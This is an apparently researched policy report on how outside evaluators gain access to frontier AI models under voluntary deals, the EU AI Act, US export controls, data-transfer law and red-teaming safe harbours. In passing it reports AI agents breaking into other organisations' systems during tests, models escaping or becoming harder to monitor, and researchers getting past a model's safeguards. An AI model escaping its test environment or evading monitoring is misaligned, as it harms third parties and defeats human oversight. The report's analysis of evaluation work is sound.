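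British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a related fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British institute that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious".

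This explanation fits the exclusion of everyone outside the United States, but it fits the companies' other choices less well. OpenAI let AISI test its most powerful model within days of the Mythos 5.1 release, and Anthropic gave ENISA Mythos 5. Three weeks later Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that it equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported there. A company trying to limit those abilities to Americans would be unlikely to have put them on general sale, even with safeguards.

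Anthropic may instead have worried about leaks or about AISI's competence. The timing fits, because AISI had disclosed its incident in August and didn't resume most of its paused tests until the week of 1 October. But those concerns should have applied to GPT-6 Astra too, and they don't explain why Anthropic excluded every other foreign organisation. It also isn't obvious that the Americans were better at testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain's regulation of online speech was to blame, but the same objections apply.

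It's also possible that Anthropic was following Washington's wishes. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* makes the most direct claim, that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked it to. CNBC had already reported in August that the companies needed government approval for the lists of partners that could use their most powerful models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

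GPT-6 Astra also seems to conflict with this explanation, but the timing of the American tests could account for it. The senior official quoted by Politico said that having Americans test first was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that policy already applied in early September, OpenAI should have had to withhold Astra as well. The reported policy only delayed British access, though, so American officials could have finished with Astra, but not with Mythos 5.1, in time for the British to test before release. No published evidence shows whether this happened.

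The Next Web suggested that the decision on Mythos 5.1 may have been a one-off with no policy behind it, and that the next launch would be worth watching. If Politico's sources were right, the next launch was evidence against this, because Anthropic withheld Opus 5.5 and OpenAI withheld two of its own models. Britain had to negotiate with the US government to regain access in October, so the return of access doesn't show that the decision was a one-off.

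Washington's wishes are the best explanation on the present evidence. They account for the exclusion of all foreign organisations, the involvement of two competing companies in late September, and the return of access after talks between governments. This explanation overlaps with protectionism, because a government can use a security review to keep an advantage for its own country. Anthropic seems less likely to have been protectionist on its own initiative, because it supplied Mythos 5.2 once Washington relented.

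A few documents could settle most of the dispute:

- The White House request would show whether it came before 1 September and covered Mythos 5.1. If it covered only the models launched on 22 September, Anthropic probably made the earlier decision itself.
- The dates on which American officials finished testing GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 would show whether a delay could explain the different treatment.
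- Anthropic's letters to AISI would show whether it had asked for better security, which would support the worry about leaks.
- The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text might show how foreign evaluators fit in.

### What an agreement is worth

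For most of 2026, voluntary access worked well for UK AISI. The institute tested some of the most capable models before their public release, sometimes with the safeguards off, and published results that its government could act on. The interruption lasted about six weeks, from the release of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement. In that time Anthropic released two of its strongest models, apparently without UK AISI testing them.

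The European institute would probably find it harder to recover than AISI, which is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models and had a minister to lobby Washington for it. Even so, when Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

To reduce the damage, the institute could ask for an agreement that requires the developer to give written notice and a reason if it decides to withhold a model, and that lets the institute tell the public it did not test the model. These terms wouldn't get the institute access, but they would stop customers from assuming that it had approved a model it never saw. A contract with the developer can't bind the US government, so the institute would also need its own government to negotiate with Washington.

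Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 reports that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests mandatory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later also proposed compulsory testing, on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would do the tests, and regulators could block a release if they found the risks unacceptable.

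## Getting access by law

Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission can order a developer to provide a model, and it has had that power only since 2 August 2026. If talks with the developer failed, the European institute would have to persuade the Commission to demand access and then to appoint the institute as its tester.

In the European Commission's official online text of the Act, *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers access for evaluations, and *Article 101* covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds practical rules, such as which kinds of access the Commission can demand. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

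### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission would normally start by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act already obliges developers to write, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. In the biology case it might ask for the developer's own test results on pathogens. The Commission has to state the request's legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers can reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

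The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting documents or access. If the request is for access, the dialogue would cover the developer's internal testing and safeguards. Article 92 doesn't entitle a developer to a dialogue.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers to its questions were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If the Commission relies on systemic risk, as it could for the biology test, it doesn't have to ask for documents first. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, presents evaluation as an escalation after insufficient answers.

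On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Article 92 requires only consultation, so a government trying to protect a domestic developer could object to the test but not block it. The Commission then adopts a decision that gives its reasons, sets a deadline for access and warns of fines for refusal.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower limit for refusing access, 1% or €7.5 million, which conflicts with Article 101. Those figures match the ones Mondaq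 gives for a separate offence, misleading the authorities about AI systems.

A fine would take time. The Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The developer can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so a fine might come long after anyone needed the test.

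The Commission can act faster in an emergency. If it sees a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping the model off the market. Such an order wouldn't give the institute access, but the developer would have a reason to cooperate.

### What an access decision can demand

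The regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. Its decision can demand:

- access through an API;
- internal access, up to and beyond "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider";
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it.

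This is close to Apollo Research's proposal that outsiders should get the same access as the developer's own testers. The power to change the system's state would probably cover the experiment on o3, in which researchers edited the model's chain of thought. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission couldn't justify demanding the weights for a test that needed only the model's answers.

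The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, including latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time). Suppose the institute wants to ask the model each of its 300 questions 100 times. The 30,000 answers would take almost 21 days at one a minute, but five hours at 100 a minute. Without a minimum speed, a developer could formally comply with the decision and still make the test impractical. The regulation separately forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

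The Commission can require the developer to disable any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, to protect the test questions. The institute could then rely on a legal order instead of a contractual promise, though outsiders would still struggle to check whether the developer had obeyed. With logging off, the developer might not notice an AI agent leaving the test environment during a cyber test, so the Commission would need to monitor such a test itself.

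The regulation allows "access to model weights" but doesn't say whether the Commission can copy them to its own computers. A developer could argue that testers can do everything they need on its own servers, and the Commission would have to explain why they can't. For the biology test, which doesn't require reading the weights, the developer would have the better argument.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can demand a helpful-only version, since the regulation doesn't mention such versions. The Commission could point out that the developer's employees use them, and that it is entitled to demand employee-level access. The developer could reply that the helpful-only version is a separate research model that it has never sold. If the developer won that argument, the Commission could still ask to fine-tune the refusals out of the released model, but this would take more time and skill.

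### Who can test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally has to publish a call for applicants, and it can build a standing list from those who apply. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through the EU's procurement rules.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It also has to consider earlier appointments by the Commission and any contracts with AI developers, including those not under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts have to declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The regulation contains no rule that any single contract disqualifies an applicant.

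If the Commission applied these criteria strictly, it would lose many of the most experienced evaluators. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both have agreements with OpenAI. Christoph already considered the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A public institute with its own tests and no ties to developers would therefore be a strong candidate. But any testing contract it had signed with the developer during earlier voluntary talks might count against it.

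Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security before appointing them. A developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information or whose independence comes into serious doubt.

These confidentiality rules mostly protect the developer. The rule on logging is the regulation's main protection for the test questions, but it doesn't cover what the developer's staff might see while helping to run the test. The institute would want the Commission to address this in the conditions of the access decision.

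### Models that are not on the EU market

The power is weakest before a model's release, when the institute would most like to use it. The Future of Life Institute's annotated edition, *Article 92*, sets out the relevant definitions. A "provider" is a body that develops a model and places it on the market, and "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. These definitions don't support a claim as broad as the one in the news report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), which states that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

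The Commission may disagree. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers that signed the Code of Practice have also promised outside tests before release, subject to its exceptions. But a developer's duty to arrange a test doesn't necessarily let the Commission run its own. UK AISI's voluntary agreements have given it earlier access than Article 92 clearly guarantees to the Commission.

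The same problem arises if a developer releases a model only in the United States. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the EU market, so such a release would give the Commission no obvious claim. But the Act sets no minimum number of customers, so if the developer sold the model to even one European bank, the Commission would have a good argument that the Act applied.

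This summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which led to a dispute over these limits. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that it covers the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

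The official's position makes sense as policy, since a European company suffers the same damage whether or not the model that attacked it was on sale. It's harder to support from the text, because the definitions depend on whether a developer has supplied the model to the market, and an attack on a company doesn't do that. The Commission might do better to argue that the test became a real-world test once the agents reached outside systems. Even if a court accepted either argument, the Commission would gain power only after something had gone wrong, which wouldn't help an institute trying to find a danger beforehand.

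Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The institute should therefore also check a model's release date before asking the Commission to act.

### Developers outside the EU

A developer that sells access to European customers from computers in Texas has placed its model on the EU market, so it comes under the Act even if it has no servers or offices in Europe. The Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and Article 92 lets the Commission deal with that representative. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office now expects developers to have appointed one. Mätzler's own firm acts as a representative for AI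 developers.

Collecting a fine could be harder. The Commission can ask member states to help enforce payment, but a company may keep little money in Europe, and an American court might refuse to collect an EU penalty. The Commission has more leverage under Article 93, which lets it require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model, if it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk. A developer that earns a lot in Europe would probably rather provide access than lose those customers.

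A developer could also stop selling the model in Europe to avoid a test. The institute would then not get its result, but the Commission could still fine the developer for an earlier refusal. It has five years to do so, and each formal step, including a request for access, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

The developer's own government may also forbid it to comply, even if it wants to. The American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 make this a realistic possibility. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation contains an exception for foreign law or a procedure for resolving such a conflict. The developer could ask for more time, which the Commission can grant if the developer gives good reasons before the deadline. It could also argue that its failure to comply was neither intentional nor negligent, because its government had made compliance illegal. The Commission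 might answer that the developer chose to sell in Europe and accepted European rules.

No court has decided this question under the AI Act. The Commission would probably look for a kind of access that both governments allowed, such as an API instead of the weights. The institute could decide in advance which parts of its test it could run with less access.

### What the Commission has done so far

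The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday.) Some of the requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

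The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves it unclear whether developers had to answer. According to Mondaq, companies can ignore simple requests about certain AI systems, but risk a fine if they answer and mislead the Commission. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no exception for simple requests and requires the provider to supply the information. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports Virkkunen as saying that all the companies had replied, so the question has not yet mattered in practice.

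On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

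Some news outlets called the Commission's work an investigation in October, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But in November Virkkunen described an earlier stage, telling journalists that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

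By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no access decision under Article 92, no evaluation and no fine. It could have made an access decision privately, since Article 92 doesn't require it to publish one. ENISA got access to test Mythos 5 through negotiations, so its testing doesn't show that the power works. Nobody outside the Commission can yet say how long an access decision takes, how much access the Commission would demand in practice, or whether a developer would challenge a decision in court.

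Several civil-society groups want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

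The request for more capacity seems especially sound, because an access decision would achieve little if the AI Office had nobody ready to run the test. There is also a case for patience, since the first decision could end up in court and a weak one could damage the access power for years. Christoph draws a comparison with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year of those early cases. He argues that proceedings without fines still changed how platforms behaved. The Commission could get a similar effect with AI by evaluating a model that is clearly on the EU market, where the developer would have less to dispute.

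### Britain and the United States

Neither the British nor the American arrangements give a public body a published power like Article 92. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who gets to examine the model | Can a public body compel access? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| UK | UK AISI | No |
| US federal testing framework | American officials; the full rules are secret | Officially voluntary |
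| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An independent auditor, annually from 2028 | It provides for audits, not for tests by a foreign institute |

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so when it lost early access in September, ministers had to negotiate. A British law could give the institute a right to test models sold in Britain, but Britain would face the same difficulties as the EU with unreleased models and American restrictions.

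The White House has not published the American federal framework, which stems from an order of 2 June 2026. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objects that the public can't learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who gets early access to the models. He accepts that officials should withhold details that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he sees no reason to hide basic definitions, such as which models count as "covered", and he warns that secrecy invites suspicions of political favouritism.

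Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally wary of regulation, and he relies on press reports about a document he hasn't seen. But the objection doesn't depend on what the framework says. An outsider can't tell whether a company passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or received special treatment. A European institute also can't tell whether the framework allows a developer to share a model with foreign testers, so it can't take the rules into account when planning.

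The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has public deadlines. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December each would have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor inside a company could see a great deal, but the company hires the auditor, and the Accord gives nobody a legal right to access.

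Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits suit questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures. They are less suited to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an auditor who visited once a year could miss the chance to test either model before its release.

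## Checking which transfers across borders are lawful

Even if a developer agrees to a test, or the Commission orders one, another government may forbid part of it because the weights, the model's answers, the test data or a person would have to cross a border. The most important recent example is a US order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide.

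### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is an individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation incorporated outside it (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

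Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which implement that Act, allow a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

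Neither ground obviously justifies cutting off a British or French user. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to apply the military intelligence rule to every foreign person. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

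The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and considers the facts unclear.

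Anthropic's statement said only that it had disabled the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the company said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes. Checking who logs in also wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's internal software may send prompts to a model on behalf of foreign employees or contractors who have no account.

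UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

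### Trusted partners and the end of the order

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic, quoted by Mayer Brown, described the partners as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

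The exemption covered foreign employees of both Anthropic and the partners, so a British engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos 5, while a British government tester still needed a licence. Fable 5 stayed under the order, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It had also trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon reported.

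The department can bring the requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reinstating it and offered no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* concludes that users in allied countries can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. No order now applies to these two models, but an evaluator planning a month of tests should allow for losing access partway through.

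### Exports, re-exports and deemed exports

American export rules cover technology as well as goods, so sending a file can be an export. Suppose a British evaluator works with a developer in California whose weights are under export control. The rules distinguish several kinds of transfer:

- If the developer sends the weights to London, that is an export.
- If the evaluator's institute then sends them to Singapore, that is a re-export.
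- If the institute passes them to another British laboratory instead, that is an in-country transfer.
- If the developer shows her the weights in California, that is a deemed export to Britain.
- If she shows them to a French colleague in London, that may be a deemed re-export to France.

For a deemed export, the department looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A French citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada would count as Canadian. A British citizen with a US green card is not a foreign person.

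An export needs a licence only if export rules restrict the item, the destination, the recipient or the intended use. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes this more cautiously as a policy of not enforcing the rule, so a developer sending weights abroad should check whether it still applies. Openly downloadable weights are generally outside the export rules, which exempt published software.

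### Whether an answer releases technology

In most outside evaluations, the evaluator sends prompts to a model and gets text back. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard essay argues that answering a prompt releases neither, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The essay relies on a 2016 rule in which the department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the department's website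 in June.

The department could reply that a user who can collect enough of a model's answers has received the technology in another form, because training another model on those answers (distillation) can copy much of the original's ability. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this.

The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that a model's answer likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

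This comparison works best for a foreign user inside the United States, because the exclusion applies only there. Sending controlled object code to London is still an export. But an evaluator in London who asks the model questions receives no source code, object code or weights, so she can argue more simply that the model never left California. The distillation argument would be stronger if she collected millions of answers with their log-probabilities, which make a model easier to imitate, than if she asked a few hundred questions. A developer can limit the number of answers without banning every foreign user.

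Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use certain items, if it explained, for example, how to build a controlled cyber weapon. This could matter more for dangerous-capability tests. The user plainly receives the answer, which avoids the argument about whether she has received the model. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any such answers. That is a good objection to the June order, but it wouldn't protect a tester who deliberately got a model to produce controlled information.

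Congress may settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that the department doesn't have this power yet. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, instead says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill would "clarify" the department's authority, and expects it could affect how officials treat AI models. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

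Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers and asked the court to cancel it. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court did not rule on whether an answer can be an export.

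The published arguments better support the traditional reading. It fits the department's own opinions, and the June letter contains no reason for departing from them. But a developer facing criminal penalties will probably comply before disputing the order, as Anthropic did, so a foreign evaluator could lose access even if the order was unlawful.

### London, California and Singapore

The table shows how both readings apply to a British evaluator who is not a US resident, assuming an order worded like the June letter is in force. Without such an order or some other control on the model, she would probably not need a licence in any of the four cases.

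| Arrangement | Traditional reading | Commerce's reading in June |
|---|---|---|
| She queries the model from London | No export of the model | Export to Britain; licence needed |
| She works in the developer's California office | Prompts are fine; seeing weights or source code is a deemed export | Deemed export from the first prompt; licence needed |
| She receives the weights in London | Export; licence needed | Export; licence needed |
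| She uses an enclave in Singapore | Possibly no export if the weights stay encrypted | Licence needed for her access |

Under Commerce's reading, travelling to California would make little difference for the evaluator, because the order applied to foreign people wherever they were. Under the traditional reading, the effect of travelling would depend on what the developer showed her. She could type the same questions as in London, but an engineer who opened a file of weights on a shared screen might accidentally make a deemed export. Internal documents need the same care, because unpublished instructions for building a controlled model could also count as technology under export rules.

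The weights are the clearest case. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". The developer should assume that an order like the one in June would apply to sending them to London.

Transfers to Singapore are a harder case. Section 734.18 of the regulations exempts sending and storing unclassified technology if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. The developer could use this exemption to send encrypted weights to Singapore. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the exemption mentions sending, taking and storing, not running. The developer could argue that no person ever reads the decrypted weights. It would be safer to get the department's opinion first or to put the enclave in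 the United States, where the only remaining question would be the evaluator's remote access.

In all four cases she also has to consider whether she can lawfully receive the model's answers. If her biology test gets a helpful-only model to explain how to produce a controlled pathogen, that explanation might itself be controlled technology, even on the traditional reading of access to the model. The developer could keep the answers in the United States, have a cleared American grade them and send her only the scores, but then she couldn't check the grading herself.

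Sending her questions abroad may also require permission. Britain and the EU control electronic transfers of certain dual-use technology, including some information about producing dangerous pathogens. Public information is generally exempt, but a private test may contain unpublished details. The European institute should ask its own export authority before uploading such questions to an American server.

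### Personal data from the EU and China

A biology test may contain no personal data, but its logs will probably include the testers' names and email addresses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sending these to an organisation outside the European Economic Area requires a legal basis for the transfer. Letting a separate American company read them remotely on a European server usually counts as a transfer too.

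The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Britain has one. In the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so the institute should check whether the developer is on the framework's list. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the case appealed.

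If the destination country has no adequacy decision, as with Singapore, the institute would usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses with the recipient. It must also check whether local law would let the authorities read the data despite the contract, and add protection such as encryption if necessary. The GDPR allows exceptions, such as when people explicitly consent after being told the risks, but these suit occasional transfers better than a regular testing programme. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

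Since March 2024, China has generally required a government security assessment before an organisation sends abroad the ordinary personal data of more than a million people, or the sensitive data, such as health or biometric information, of 10,000 or more. Both totals are counted from 1 January of the year of the transfer. Smaller transfers can usually use a standard contract or certification instead. Ordinary data about fewer than 100,000 people are exempt from all three procedures, unless the sender operates critical infrastructure. "Important data", which could endanger national security or public health if leaked, need an assessment whatever the amount.

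If the European institute sent its biology questions to a model hosted in China, these rules would rarely stop the answers from coming back. They exempt personal data that arrive from abroad for processing and then leave again, as long as nobody adds Chinese personal data or important data. For a deeper test, the institute might ask a Chinese developer for samples of its training data or records of real conversations, and the developer might need approval before sending them. The institute could instead ask to search the data inside China and take only totals out of the country, but even totals could be important data if they revealed something sensitive.

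### Terms of use and safe harbours

An evaluator that uses a public API has to accept the developer's terms, which can be stricter than the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both list the countries where customers may use their services. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by businesses from unsupported countries such as China. A Chinese-owned testing firm in Singapore could therefore be ineligible even though Singapore is on Anthropic's list.

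Openly downloadable weights can have similar limits. Under its Llama 4 policy, Meta does not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there. An EU institute could easily download the files but would need Meta's permission to test them on its own machines.

A developer's terms can also forbid the test itself. OpenAI's terms prohibit bypassing its safeguards, and Anthropic's prohibit jailbreaking to get harmful output without its approval. Evaluators have to attempt this to find out whether the safeguards work. The developer could suspend the account halfway through the test, or in theory sue. Anthropic also introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so a private test run on ordinary terms would stay on the company's servers for that long.

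*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two promises from developers to protect people who test models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would commit not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop it from suspending their accounts for that work. The paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, because a developer might otherwise favour friendly researchers.

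The proposal has partly become practice in the EU. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, signatories commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators they give access to after release. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The commitment doesn't cover everyone who opens an account, so an evaluator should get confirmation that it qualifies.

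Legal protection is patchier in the United States. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it's unclear whether testing a model's knowledge of biology counts as security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI research from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had found that the researchers' problems came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, not from that ban. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

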